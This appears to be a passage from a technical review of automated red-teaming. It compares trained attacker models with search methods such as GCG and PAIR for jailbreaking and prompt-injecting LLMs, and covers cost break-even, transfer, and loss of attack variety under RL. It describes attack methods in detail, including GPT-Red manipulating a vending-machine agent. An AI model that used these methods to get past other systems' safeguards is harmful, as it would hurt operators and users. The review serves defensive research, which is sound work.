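The difference in query budget probably matters less than it appears. When the evolutionary search succeeded, it needed a median of 37 queries to find its first working attack, well within AutoInject's limit of 260. Gemini 2.5 Pro also writes far better than AutoInject's model, and it could rewrite the whole injection, while AutoInject could only add up to 30 tokens to a fixed template that never worked on this target by itself.

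The figures therefore show that each method can find failures in Meta-SecAlign-70B, but they don't show which of reinforcement learning, text search and token-gradient search finds the most. Chen and colleagues expect AutoInject would also improve with a stronger attacker model, but leave that experiment to future work.

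## What does a trained attacker gain over starting each search afresh?

The computation spent training an attacker can be spread over many goals, whereas direct search usually starts afresh for each one. Training is therefore worthwhile only if there are enough goals and the attacker still works on goals and targets it didn't train on.

### The break-even number of goals

Suppose training costs $T$, a direct search costs $c_s$ per goal, and the trained attacker costs $c_a$ per goal. For $n$ goals, search costs $n c_s$ and the trained attacker costs $T + n c_a$. The two are equal when

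$$n^* = \frac{T}{c_s - c_a}$$

which is the training cost divided by the saving per goal. With more than $n^*$ goals, training is cheaper.

In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to add readable suffixes to harmful requests. Training against targets of the same size took 16 hours and 12 minutes on two A100 processors, or 1,944 processor-minutes. The model then wrote each suffix in one or two seconds, whereas GCG took 20 to 23 minutes per suffix, as did AutoDAN, a gradient search that favours readable text. If each search used one processor, the trained model would take less total processor time beyond about 85 to 94 requests, or half that many if each search used two.

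How many queries a trained attacker saves depends heavily on how many the alternative uses. Training PISmith took about 15,000 queries, and the attacker then needs only one query to try a new goal. The table compares it with evolutionary search and PAIR, but the figures come from different papers and targets, so they are only illustrative.

| Alternative to training | Queries per goal | Break-even |
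|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search, full budget | 800 | 19 goals |
| PAIR, full budget | 50 | 306 goals |
| Evolutionary search, median when it succeeded on Meta-SecAlign-70B | 37 | 417 goals |

The formula also assumes that both methods succeed equally often. In Yin and colleagues' tests, PISmith succeeded far more often than PAIR, so the advantage of training there was larger than the table suggests.

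Sampling from the untrained attacker is often the alternative that needs the fewest queries. If each draw succeeds with probability $p$, a success takes $1/p$ draws on average. If training takes 15,000 queries and raises the success rate per attempt to 50%, a success then takes two queries on average.

| Success rate before training | Queries saved per goal | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 1,875 goals |
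| 1% | 98 | 153 goals |
| 0.1% | 998 | 15 goals |

Training becomes worthwhile soonest where the untrained attacker rarely succeeds. The cold-start problem is also worst in those cases, and the methods for getting around it, such as partial credit and easier targets, add to $T$.

Published efficiency figures often leave $T$ out. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025), for example, concludes that trained attackers find vulnerabilities quickly, but it measures efficiency as the average number of attempts per successful jailbreak, which does not include training the attacker.

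### Generators that learn from token search

Some of the first reusable attackers were trained on the results of direct search. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) ran GCG on 445 harmful requests and trained Llama 2 7B to write suffixes like those that had worked.

Liao and Sun got far more training data from GCG than its normal output, the one suffix with the lowest loss. A suffix with a low total loss can still fail if the loss on the first token is high, because the target model then tends to open with a refusal and keep refusing. Many suffixes with a higher loss worked. When Liao and Sun tested every candidate that GCG had tried, the success rate on 30 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 20% to 77%. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), a follow-up paper, reports that the training set included 200 successful suffixes for each request, to keep any one request from dominating.

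Liao and Sun then tested the generator on 100 new requests to Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Method | Time for 100 requests | Requests broken |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, a new search for each request | 122 hours | 1% |
| The same, testing every candidate | 122 hours | 16% |
| GCG, one shared suffix | 6 hours | 39% |
| The same search, testing 257 shared suffixes | 6 hours | 94% |
| Generator, 200 suffixes per request | 6 minutes | 99% |

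The six minutes don't include the time needed to produce the training data. At 1.22 hours per request, GCG would have needed about 543 hours, or 23 days on one processor, for the 445 training requests. A generator trained on $m$ searches saves no time overall until it has replaced roughly $m$ searches of the same length, which here means about 445 new requests. Someone who needed attacks on the original requests anyway would spend extra time only on fine-tuning.

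The shared suffixes are a better comparison for the generator than the separate searches, because they are also computed only once and need no attacker weights. On the 100 requests, the generator's success rate was five percentage points higher than theirs, but it used about ninety times the processor time. The gain was larger on a set of requests with new categories of harm and different phrasing, where 257 shared suffixes succeeded on 80% of requests and 200 from the generator succeeded on 99%.

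The very low success rates for separate searches also come partly from the choice of test requests. Liao and Sun took 56 of the 100 from those that GCG had failed to break even when they tested every candidate. The generator broke all 56 with 1,000 suffixes per request. None of its suffixes matched any of the 192,000 candidates that GCG had tried for each request, so it did more than copy the searches it had learned from. A language model can evidently learn to write gibberish that works from examples supplied by a search.

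Transfer to closed models was uneven. When the generator was trained on data from four open models, its attacks succeeded on up to 99% of 50 requests against a 2024 version of GPT-3.5 but at most 12% against GPT-4.

AdvPrompter combines search and training in a loop. For each training request, a search builds a suffix one token at a time. At each position, the attacker proposes 48 likely tokens, and the search keeps those that make the target more likely to comply and the text easy to read. The search needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients. The attacker then trains on the finished suffixes, so the next search starts from better candidates. Paulus and colleagues call this amortised optimisation. They also tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, but it didn't produce an effective attacker.

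On Vicuna 7B, AdvPrompter broke 87.5% of the test requests within ten attempts, compared with 82.7% for shared GCG suffixes. On Llama 2 7B Chat, it broke only 7.7%. That rate rose to 46.1% when the researchers first trained the attacker on suffixes found against Vicuna 13B, an easier target. These rates come from a judge that looks for refusal phrases. They were 10% to 15% lower under a stricter judge, but the methods ranked in the same order. The break-even of 85 to 94 goals therefore means little for Llama 2 without the extra training, because the suffixes take only two seconds to write but nearly always fail.

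### Goals absent from training

The clearest way to test whether an attacker's training carries over is to give it goals of a kind it has never trained on. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues ran this test at NVIDIA in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), using an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model and GRPO. They took 15 training goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. Most involved making the target produce offensive text, such as insults or threats. The six held-out goals all concerned code, such as getting the target to write malware or import software packages that don't exist.

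A much larger Qwen model turned each goal's description into specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a list of criteria for success. Training used 36,220 attack instructions built from these. During training, a language model judged the target's replies against the criteria. The reward was −0.2 for an output with no usable attack, 0 for a failed attack and 1 for a successful one. For the held-out goals, garak's own programs judged the replies, so the attacker could not have learned to exploit those programs.

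| Attacker | Trained goals | Held-out goals |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.89% | 20.87% |
| Trained, best on validation | 85% | 29.35% |

Training raised success by 51 points on the trained goals and by about eight on the held-out ones. Another version of the attacker, trained against a copy of the untrained Qwen model, reached 37.8% on the held-out goals. The researchers chose a different version as the best overall because of its results on the trained goals, so a user who couldn't judge performance on new goals in advance would probably have chosen the attacker that was weaker on them.

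Training reduced the average number of attempts per success on held-out goals from about 4.8 to 3.4, which is too small a gain to make up quickly for the attacks used in training. The setting that was strongest on trained goals made three passes over the training instructions. That is about 109,000 attacks even at one attack per instruction per pass, and GRPO needs more than one. At that count, training would reduce the total number of attempts only after roughly 78,000 successes on new goals.

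The test itself may account for some of the low success. On a few held-out goals, both attackers scored zero because the large Qwen model had changed the goal so much that garak was checking for something else. The only baseline was the untrained model, which received the same detailed instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well a fresh search would have done on the new goals.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) found better transfer between goals. The goals were 14 safety policies, each covering a category such as violent crime or defamation. The attacker, Gemma 3 27B, read a policy and could write any prompt that might make Llama 3.1 8B violate it. A prompt counted as a success only if all five of the target's replies were unsafe.

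The researchers trained the attacker on the nine policies where it already succeeded more than 10% of the time and held back the five harder ones. Its success rate rose two- to fourfold on both groups. Over all 14 policies, one version of the trained attacker averaged 56.2%, up from 21.1% before training. The difference from the NVIDIA result may come from the larger attacker, or from the held-back policies being more similar to the trained ones.

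Hu and colleagues trained this attacker with direct preference optimisation (DPO), not the reinforcement learning loop that RL-Hammer and PISmith use. They first sampled a large batch of prompts from the untrained model and scored them. DPO then took pairs of these prompts and made the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The attacker never tried new prompts on the target during training, so it could learn only from the untrained model's prompts and their scores.

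Both papers found that more training can make an attacker worse on new goals. Hu and colleagues saw success on held-out policies decline with more than 3,000 training examples per policy. Padmakumar and colleagues found that success on some held-out goals peaked earlier than success on trained goals, and they suspect overfitting after the first pass. If a red teamer keeps training while success on the trained goals is still rising, the attacker may become less reusable on new goals, which weakens the reason for training it.

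### What the equal-compute comparison compares

*Jailbreak-Zero* also compares attacks at equal compute, but its own attacker in that comparison is the untrained Gemma 3. For each of 200 HarmBench requests, the model writes many prompts in parallel from simple instructions. The attack tests these prompts on two small open models that stand in for the target, then sends the 30 that did best to the target itself. It succeeds if any of the 30 works. The paper compares this attack with PAIR and with AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies, and all three use Gemma 3.

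| Attack | GPT-4o, equal queries | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equal queries | GPT-4o, equal tokens | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-Zero, untrained | 98.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% | 92.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 91.0% | 37.5% | 86.5% | 37.0% |
| PAIR | 56.5% | 28.0% | 39.0% | 22.0% |

The result favours sampling in parallel over refining one prompt at a time, but it isn't evidence for or against training the attacker. The equal-query setting counts runs of the attacker, so it leaves out the many replies from the two stand-in models used to help choose the best 30 prompts. Both target models date from 2024. Against GPT-5, the same attack succeeded on 14% of requests with minimal reasoning and 23% with low reasoning.

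### New targets

An attacker that must be retrained for each target model spreads its training compute over far fewer goals. Individual prompts often transfer between models, however. Among five open models that Hu and colleagues tested, 61% to 89% of the prompts that broke one model also broke another, depending on the pair. Transfer was weakest to Llama 3 8B, which was also among the safest models. About 62% of the prompts that broke Mistral 24B also broke Llama 3 8B, compared with 86% in the reverse direction.

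A learned way of choosing instructions can also transfer between targets. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) leaves the attacker's weights unchanged and trains a small network to choose which instructions to give it. The network's choices beat random combinations of instructions even on a target it had not trained on. The experiments covered only three open models, and runs took 10 to 12 hours.

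A target also changes when its developer fixes the failures that the attacker found. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse the successful prompts, retrained the attacker on the new version, and repeated the cycle. The trained attacker's success rate fell from 48.4% to 42.1% and then 39.4%, while an untrained attacker in a parallel experiment fell from 21.1% to 17.5% and then 13.7%. The trained attacker stayed ahead only because it was trained on new data in each round. In the break-even formula, $n$ is then the number of goals attacked before the next retraining.

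### GPT-Red

The largest published effort to train an attacker is OpenAI's, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and used roughly as much compute as OpenAI spent on the reinforcement learning stage of its recent production models. They call it the largest documented safety training run. They included ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would keep its general abilities.

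The attacker trains by self-play, meaning that the models it attacks, which Wallace and colleagues call defenders, train at the same time. Each training episode gives a defender a task, such as searching the web for a user, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking simulated private data. The program pauses the defender and lets the attacker rewrite one tool result or a small set of files.

The attacker can test drafts of an attack before it submits one. A tool runs the defender on each draft and returns what the defender did, often with its token probabilities and feedback from judges. When the attacker submits its final version, the program discards the test runs, checks that a realistic adversary could make the attack, and lets the defender continue. The attacker gets a reward if its attack is valid and achieves its goal, and the defender gets one for resisting and finishing the user's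 task. The algorithm then updates both models.

Self-play gives the attacker a series of gradually harder targets, much like the sequence of models in *Climbing the Hill*. In a smaller controlled experiment, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly every version of the defender, including early ones.

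To find out how much the testing tool helps, the researchers gave an attacker the same number of queries either as independent attempts (best-of-N) or in sequence, so that it saw each result before trying again. The attacker succeeded more often with sequential queries, and the gap grew with the number of queries. The attacker was a frozen model without refusal training, so the result shows the benefit of feedback during an attack, not of training the attacker.

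OpenAI's result appears to contradict *Jailbreak-Zero*, where parallel sampling did better, but the attackers and tasks were very different. PAIR's attacker had to work out from a refusal what to try next, while OpenAI's could read the defender's full behaviour. Without training, the very small model in Chen and colleagues' experiments gained almost nothing from feedback. Feedback probably helps more when the attacker is capable enough to use it and the feedback contains more than a refusal.

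Another test used scenarios from a public prompt injection competition held in 2025, with models writing new attacks against GPT-5.1 in place of the human-written ones. With a single attempt and no access to the defender, GPT-5.5 succeeded about as often as the people had. Access to the testing tool raised its success rate, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red tended to call the tool more often, but it also beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of calls.

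Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than human red-teamers in general, because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it would never consider. In this test, people had already designed the scenarios, and GPT-Red only had to supply the attack.

A further test comes closer to measuring what training added, because GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 started from the same weights and used the same tools. Each tried to get a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini to leak data in ten scenarios absent from GPT-Red's training. The attackers could choose which scenario to work on and carry lessons from one to the next. Both made similar progress on the easier scenarios for the same number of tokens, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. With ten scenarios and three runs per attacker, the evidence is thin, but it suggests that training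 helps mainly on hard goals. The break-even formula doesn't apply where a search stalls completely, because more searching wouldn't produce the same result.

GPT-Red also succeeded on a real system outside its training, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to \$0.50, order a new item worth over \$100 and offer it for \$0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

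In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Training only the attacker, against a fixed defender, made it better against that defender and worse against others. An attacker trained this way would have to find enough failures in that one model to justify the training.

The researchers therefore trained the attacker against many defenders. In a test with an early version of GPT-Red, they used nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks found against each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which Wallace and colleagues take as evidence that the attacker had learned to probe each defender for its own weaknesses. Failed transfer alone does not establish this, because attacks on a weak defender would also fail on a strong one if the attacker had used the same approach on both. The evidence for specialisation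 would be clearest if attacks failed in both directions between defenders of similar strength.

If the attacker adapts to each defender, it reuses a skill at finding attacks rather than a stock of prompts. That would make it more useful against future models, but it would still need to query each new one.

OpenAI's GPT-Red paper reports no comparison with token-gradient search, so it is unknown how GPT-Red compares with a recent version of that method on the same defender. Wallace and colleagues call token optimisation "distinct and complementary" to their approach, and object that it often requires access to weights, uses many queries and transfers poorly. However, OpenAI has the weights of its own models, so the need for access would not have prevented a test.

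OpenAI built both GPT-Red and the defenders and measured the results itself, mostly in internal tests. The company has a practical reason to want a strong attacker, since it uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its production models. This use also spreads the cost of training GPT-Red over a very large number of goals. GPT-Red's average success rate on the competition scenarios fell below 4% against GPT-5.6, which had trained on its attacks. Other attackers may succeed more often, since the attacker trained in stages in *Climbing the Hill* broke GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family, in most test cases.

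## Why does a trained attacker settle on one exploit?

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders partly because an attacker that faced only one often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The training objective is part of the cause. The reward measures success but not variety, and only the KL penalty discourages the attacker from moving away from how it wrote before training.

### The best attacker under a KL penalty

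The formula given earlier for the best possible attacker follows from a short derivation. Take a single goal, and let $r(x)$ be the average reward of the prompt $x$, which equals its success rate if the reward is 0 or 1. Training looks for the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\sum_x q(x)\,r(x) - \beta \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{q_0(x)}$$

At the maximum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one prompt to another can't improve the total. The derivative with respect to $q(x)$ must therefore be the same number $c$ for every prompt:

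$$r(x) - \beta\log\frac{q(x)}{q_0(x)} - \beta = c$$

Solving for $q(x)$, and scaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1, gives the formula $q^*(x) \propto q_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which contains a similar proof, describes the result as the starting model tilted exponentially by the reward. For any two prompts $a$ and $b$, the scaling cancels:

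$$\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)} = \frac{q_0(a)}{q_0(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If $a$ and $b$ succeed equally often, the exponential equals 1 and the prompts keep their original proportions. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the same rule for any set of outputs with equal reward.

An attacker can keep the starting model's proportions among successful prompts and still lose most of its variety. Suppose 0.9% of the starting model's prompts present the request as a story, 0.1% ask for a translation, and both kinds always work while everything else fails. With a weak penalty, the best attacker writes stories about 90% of the time and translations about 10%. The ratio is still nine to one, but the other 99% of the starting model's output has almost disappeared. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the optimum itself tends to be concentrated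 when the penalty is weak and successful outputs earn equal rewards.

If the success rates differ, a small $\beta$ greatly magnifies the difference. The table shows how many times more likely the better attack becomes relative to the original proportions.

| $\beta$ | 90% success against 80% | 90% success against 89% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 2.7 |
| 0.005 | 485 million | 7.4 |

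A red teamer would want to know about both the 90% attack and the 80% attack. But if the two had started out equally common, an attacker trained with a $\beta$ of 0.01 would write the weaker one only about once for every 22,000 times it wrote the stronger one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every output the starting model could produce, and concludes that it cannot collapse. This is true only in the sense that no probability falls to exactly zero, and a tester who draws a hundred attacks is very unlikely to see the weaker one.

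Perez and colleagues' reward, $-\log(1-r)$, magnified differences further because it has no upper limit. Under their lightest penalty, the formula makes a question the judge rated 0.99 about 215 times more likely, relative to one rated 0.9, than it was before training. Under their heaviest penalty, the factor is 32. The attacker that kept asking about being invisible was trained with the lightest penalty.

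With no penalty, the best attacker uses only the prompts with the highest reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would be true even if the attacker could explore every possible prompt. If several prompts tie for the highest reward, an attacker that uses only one of them scores the same as an attacker that uses any mixture of them.

Retraining can weaken the penalty even if $\beta$ stays the same. Some developers may train an attacker in rounds and measure the penalty from the previous round's attacker instead of the original model. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ again, so $m$ rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty of $\beta/m$. For example, ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta = 0.01$.

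GRPO also weakens the penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that the standard formula depends on a simple sum of reward and penalty, which GRPO breaks by scaling rewards within each group. With pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate of $p$, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the weight of the reward by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That factor is 2 when half the attacks succeed and about 10 when 1% or 99% do, so the same $\beta$ restrains a GRPO attacker less than the table implies.

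### Early luck

Small samples can make an attacker drop one of two equally successful attacks, even though this moves it away from the optimum. If two framings each make up 1% of the attacker's prompts, about 85% of groups of 16 prompts will contain no example of a given framing. When one framing appears and succeeds, GRPO makes it more likely, so it appears in more groups and is reinforced more often. The other framing is not reinforced until it appears by chance, and by then the group's average reward is higher, so a success increases its probability less.

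*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) examines a simple version of this problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options and receives noisy rewards. The learner is trained with policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO. When two options are almost equally good and the others are much worse, it drops the bad options and "picks a winner" at random from the good ones, unless the learning rate is very small.

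A KL penalty pulls the proportions back towards their starting values, but only weakly if its coefficient is small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that poor exploration only partly explains the collapse, because maximising average reward itself creates pressure towards it. In this account, the penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning.

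### Measuring variety

An attacker that can choose its own topic may narrow to only a few. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 54.7% of the questions from an attacker trained against a fixed target were about stealing and 23.1% about killing. An attacker that is given a goal can't change the topic, so it narrows the ways it presents the request.

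Word counts may miss this second kind of narrowing, because two prompts can share no phrases and still use the same trick. Perez and colleagues counted unique three-word sequences, and another common measure, Self-BLEU, scores how much wording each output shares with the others. Embedding distance is meant to capture meaning instead. An encoder model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists, and the distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists.

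The Microsoft paper *Learning to Attack and Defend* concludes that the reward favours whichever framing works reliably and gives the attacker no reason to look for another. Its attacker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, was trained for 200 steps of GRPO against GPT-4.1. Across eight attacks for each test request, it nearly always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. A training bonus for less predictable wording raised the average embedding distance only from 0.30 to 0.34, while the success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. Most of the added variety was superficial, such as a screenplay in place of a novel.

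In the same paper, researchers also trained attackers and defenders together. The defender trained against the 14-billion-parameter attacker failed on 4.7% of HarmBench requests, down from 18.8%. On a set of prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules, it still failed on 24.0%, down from 39.3%. The researchers suggest it may have struggled there because the attacks it trained on were so narrow.

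Their comparison of trained attackers left out the untrained model, so the distances don't show how much variety training removed.

### Three runs that tracked the narrowing

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of diversity directly. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each of the 12 rounds had two GRPO updates to the attacker, then one DPO update that taught the defender to refuse the successful attacks. Before each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. An attack earned a reward of 1 if HarmBench's classifier judged it successful and 0 otherwise. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.005.

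After every attacker update, Tava also drew eight attacks on each of 26 other requests and tested them on the original defender. The measure of variety, attack diversity retention (ADR), compares these attacks with those of the untrained attacker:

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Here $d_b(u)$ is the average embedding distance between the valid attacks on request $b$ after $u$ updates. In the second run, for example, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 after 24 updates, so the ADR was 0.60. The results in the table come from a separate final check, except the last row, which describes the final batch of training attacks.

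| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR (95% interval) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) |
| ADR, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success, untrained | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success, trained | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Successes that used a hypothetical or fictional framing | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to have smaller embedding distances even before training. Comparing attacks of similar length therefore suggests a loss of about 30% of the original spread, instead of 37% to 39%.

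In two runs, the attacks became more varied before they narrowed. The ADR reached 1.41 after one update in the first run and 1.66 after two updates in the second. Early updates were noisy because only about 4% of training attacks succeeded. Shifting from one framing to another could also make the attacks more varied for a while, since the attacker uses both framings during the shift.

Tava planned to count a run as narrowed only if the whole 95% interval was below 0.75 and the attacks still worked. All three runs missed this standard after four and eight rounds and met it after 12. Tava stopped there partly because of budget, but had already seen that the intervals were below 0.75 in every run. Stopping at such a point tends to exaggerate a decline, because the ADR fluctuates. In the first run, it had risen from 0.66 to 0.83 over two updates before falling again. Tava drew new attacks after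 deciding to stop, and their ADR was within 0.03 of the earlier figures, but they came from the same attackers and requests, and 47% to 74% of the texts were repeats.

In their 20 successes, the untrained attackers asked for the content in another form, such as a summary or a piece of code, 65% of the time and never used a hypothetical framing. If the framings had worked equally well and training had reached the optimum, requests for another form should have kept their lead. But after training, hypothetical framings were the most common in all three runs, which suggests that they had a real advantage. Their final share varied from 32% to 79%, so chance probably affected how strongly each attacker came to favor them.

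### Where the narrowing begins

Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), repeated the experiment in three versions, running each once. One kept the original training schedule, another left the defender unchanged throughout, and a third halved the attacker's learning rate.

| | Defender also trained | Defender unchanged | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
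| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Share of test attacks that succeeded after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Training the defender seems to have delayed the narrowing by about six updates, but the attacker still ended up almost as narrow as it did against a fixed defender. The size of the delay is uncertain because the first two versions had already diverged before the first defender update, even though their setups were identical until then. The defender updates were also small, at about 12 optimiser steps each, and stronger updates might have a larger effect.

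The attacker seems to start narrowing because successful attacks are more alike than valid attacks as a whole. Tava compared successful training attacks with all valid ones in the three original runs and found this pattern after every one of the 72 updates, including the first, so GRPO pushed the attacker towards a narrower set each time. In the new runs, an attack that resembled a success from the previous update was 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that resembled a failure.

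Tava also tracked the most common four-word opening among the training attacks. When the defender was also training, the share of attacks with this opening grew from at most 16% in updates 7 to 11 to at least 83% in the last four. Late in training, attacks with the opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, for an overall average of about 60%. In a group with that average, an attack that succeeds 52% of the time has an expected advantage of

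$$\frac{0.52-0.60}{\sqrt{0.60\times 0.40}} \approx -0.16$$

Tava's averages for attacks without the opening were between −0.12 and −0.18 in updates 17 to 21, so GRPO was making these attacks less likely even though about half of them worked. This did not hurt the attacker's performance by the experiment's own measure. After 24 updates, eight attempts were enough to break all 26 test requests in every version, compared with 23% of them before training.

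Other explanations fit less well. Tava's method trained on a random subset of the attacks, but that subset was as varied as the full set. Unusually large updates can't be the main cause, because the version with half the learning rate also narrowed while its updates stayed small. Greater length accounts for part of the fall in variety, and for about half of it in that version.

Tava never changed the reward, so the experiments don't prove that the reward caused the narrowing. The classifier used as the judge may also be more likely to count fictional answers as harmful, which would explain part of the successful framings' advantage.

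### Variety in sampling and token search

Sampling doesn't narrow over time, but drawing more attacks doesn't remove the attacker's blind spots. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a nine-billion-parameter reasoning model tended to censor itself when asked to write attacks. Before GRPO training, it failed on every AdvBench request against GPT-4.1 in a single turn. After training, it succeeded on 79.1%. More samples from the untrained attacker would have been varied, but most would have failed.

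Repeated token-gradient searches, by contrast, produce strings that look unrelated but may exploit the same weakness. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) ran GCG 1,200 times on Gemma 2 2B, optimizing for a single harmful request each time. Most of the suffixes also worked on more than 2% of a set of 741 requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

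The researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked different routes by which the suffix could influence the reply. Language models pass information between tokens through attention. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens just before the reply, the attacks consistently failed. Blocking other routes made them fail only occasionally. Separately, the researchers copied the attention outputs at those formatting tokens from successful attacks into failed attempts at the same requests, and most of the failed attempts then worked.

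On those tokens, a GCG suffix had more than 1.5 times the influence of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. The harmful request itself had very little influence. Suppressing this effect at least halved the attacks' success rate with little damage to the model's usefulness, so one defence could weaken many different strings.

Weaker evidence also points to a shared effect on refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a pattern in models' internal values that controls whether they refuse. It tested 100 GCG suffixes on one small model but analysed only the one that worked on a wide range of requests. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the three most successful suffixes on each model strongly suppressed the refusal pattern, while the three least successful barely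 affected it.

These studies cover small open models and don't compare repeated token searches with a trained attacker on the same target. ADR would be a poor measure for that comparison, because strings of unrelated tokens could score as highly varied even if they all worked the same way. Even when several strings work through the same mechanism inside a model, training it to resist one might not protect it from the rest.

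## Can an attacker be trained to keep its variety?

The standard objective rewards an attacker as much for its hundredth attack framed as a thriller as for its first. Researchers have tried to change this by rewarding novelty, changing the rule that updates the attacker, or retraining the target so that old attacks stop working. Nearly all report more varied attacks, but they measure variety in different ways, and some of the measures rise when an attacker merely rewords its existing attacks.

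### Rewarding novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, kept the reward and the KL penalty and added two kinds of term:

$$\max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\,r(x) - \beta\log\frac{q(x)}{q_0(x)} - \lambda_E\log q(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

The $\lambda_E$ term is an entropy bonus, which is larger for prompts the attacker was unlikely to write. The $B_i$ terms are novelty rewards. One is the negative of the prompt's Self-BLEU score against every prompt the attacker has written so far in training, and the other is the negative of its total embedding similarity to those prompts. The reward for an attack therefore falls each time the attacker repeats it.

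The entropy bonus alone changes the best possible attacker in a predictable way. Without the novelty rewards, the derivation in the previous section gives

$$q^*(x) \propto q_0(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda_E)}\; e^{r(x)/(\beta+\lambda_E)}$$

If $\lambda_E$ equals $\beta$, the exponent on $q_0$ is one half, so an attack that the starting model wrote 100 times less often than an equally successful one ends up only 10 times less common. But the bonus can't distinguish a new attack from an old one with a few random words changed. In the experiments, the bonus raised embedding diversity slightly and left Self-BLEU diversity unchanged, while the novelty rewards raised both.

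The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. In one task, it added a few words to the start of a film review so that another copy of GPT-2 would continue the review with something toxic. The attacker trained with novelty rewards got toxic text about as often as one trained without them, and its prompts were more varied by both measures. It was also more successful than the other attackers against two models tuned to follow instructions. The researchers suggest that failures were harder to find in those models, so better exploration helped. Raising the KL penalty or the sampling temperature also increased variety, but a higher penalty lowered success and a higher temperature added much less variety than the novelty rewards.

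The same small attacker found 196 prompts that made Llama 2 7B Chat give replies that a classifier labeled toxic. The four replies shown in the main text all look harmless, which casts doubt on that count. In one, the target politely explains that a Chinese cook has no personal life, and the classifier gives this reply an 88% probability of being toxic.

The novelty weights also need tuning, because a large one can outweigh the reward for success. *DiveR-CT* (2024), a later method for varied red teaming, reports that rewards based on an attacker's history encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

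### Separate goals and a memory of past attempts

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) split the task into choosing goals and finding attacks that achieve them. A language model writes a long list of goals, each with its own test of success. For prompt injection, a goal might be to make the target persuade the user to exercise daily, and the test is whether the reply urges daily exercise. The researchers also had a language model convert an existing set of human red-teaming conversations into goals and tests.

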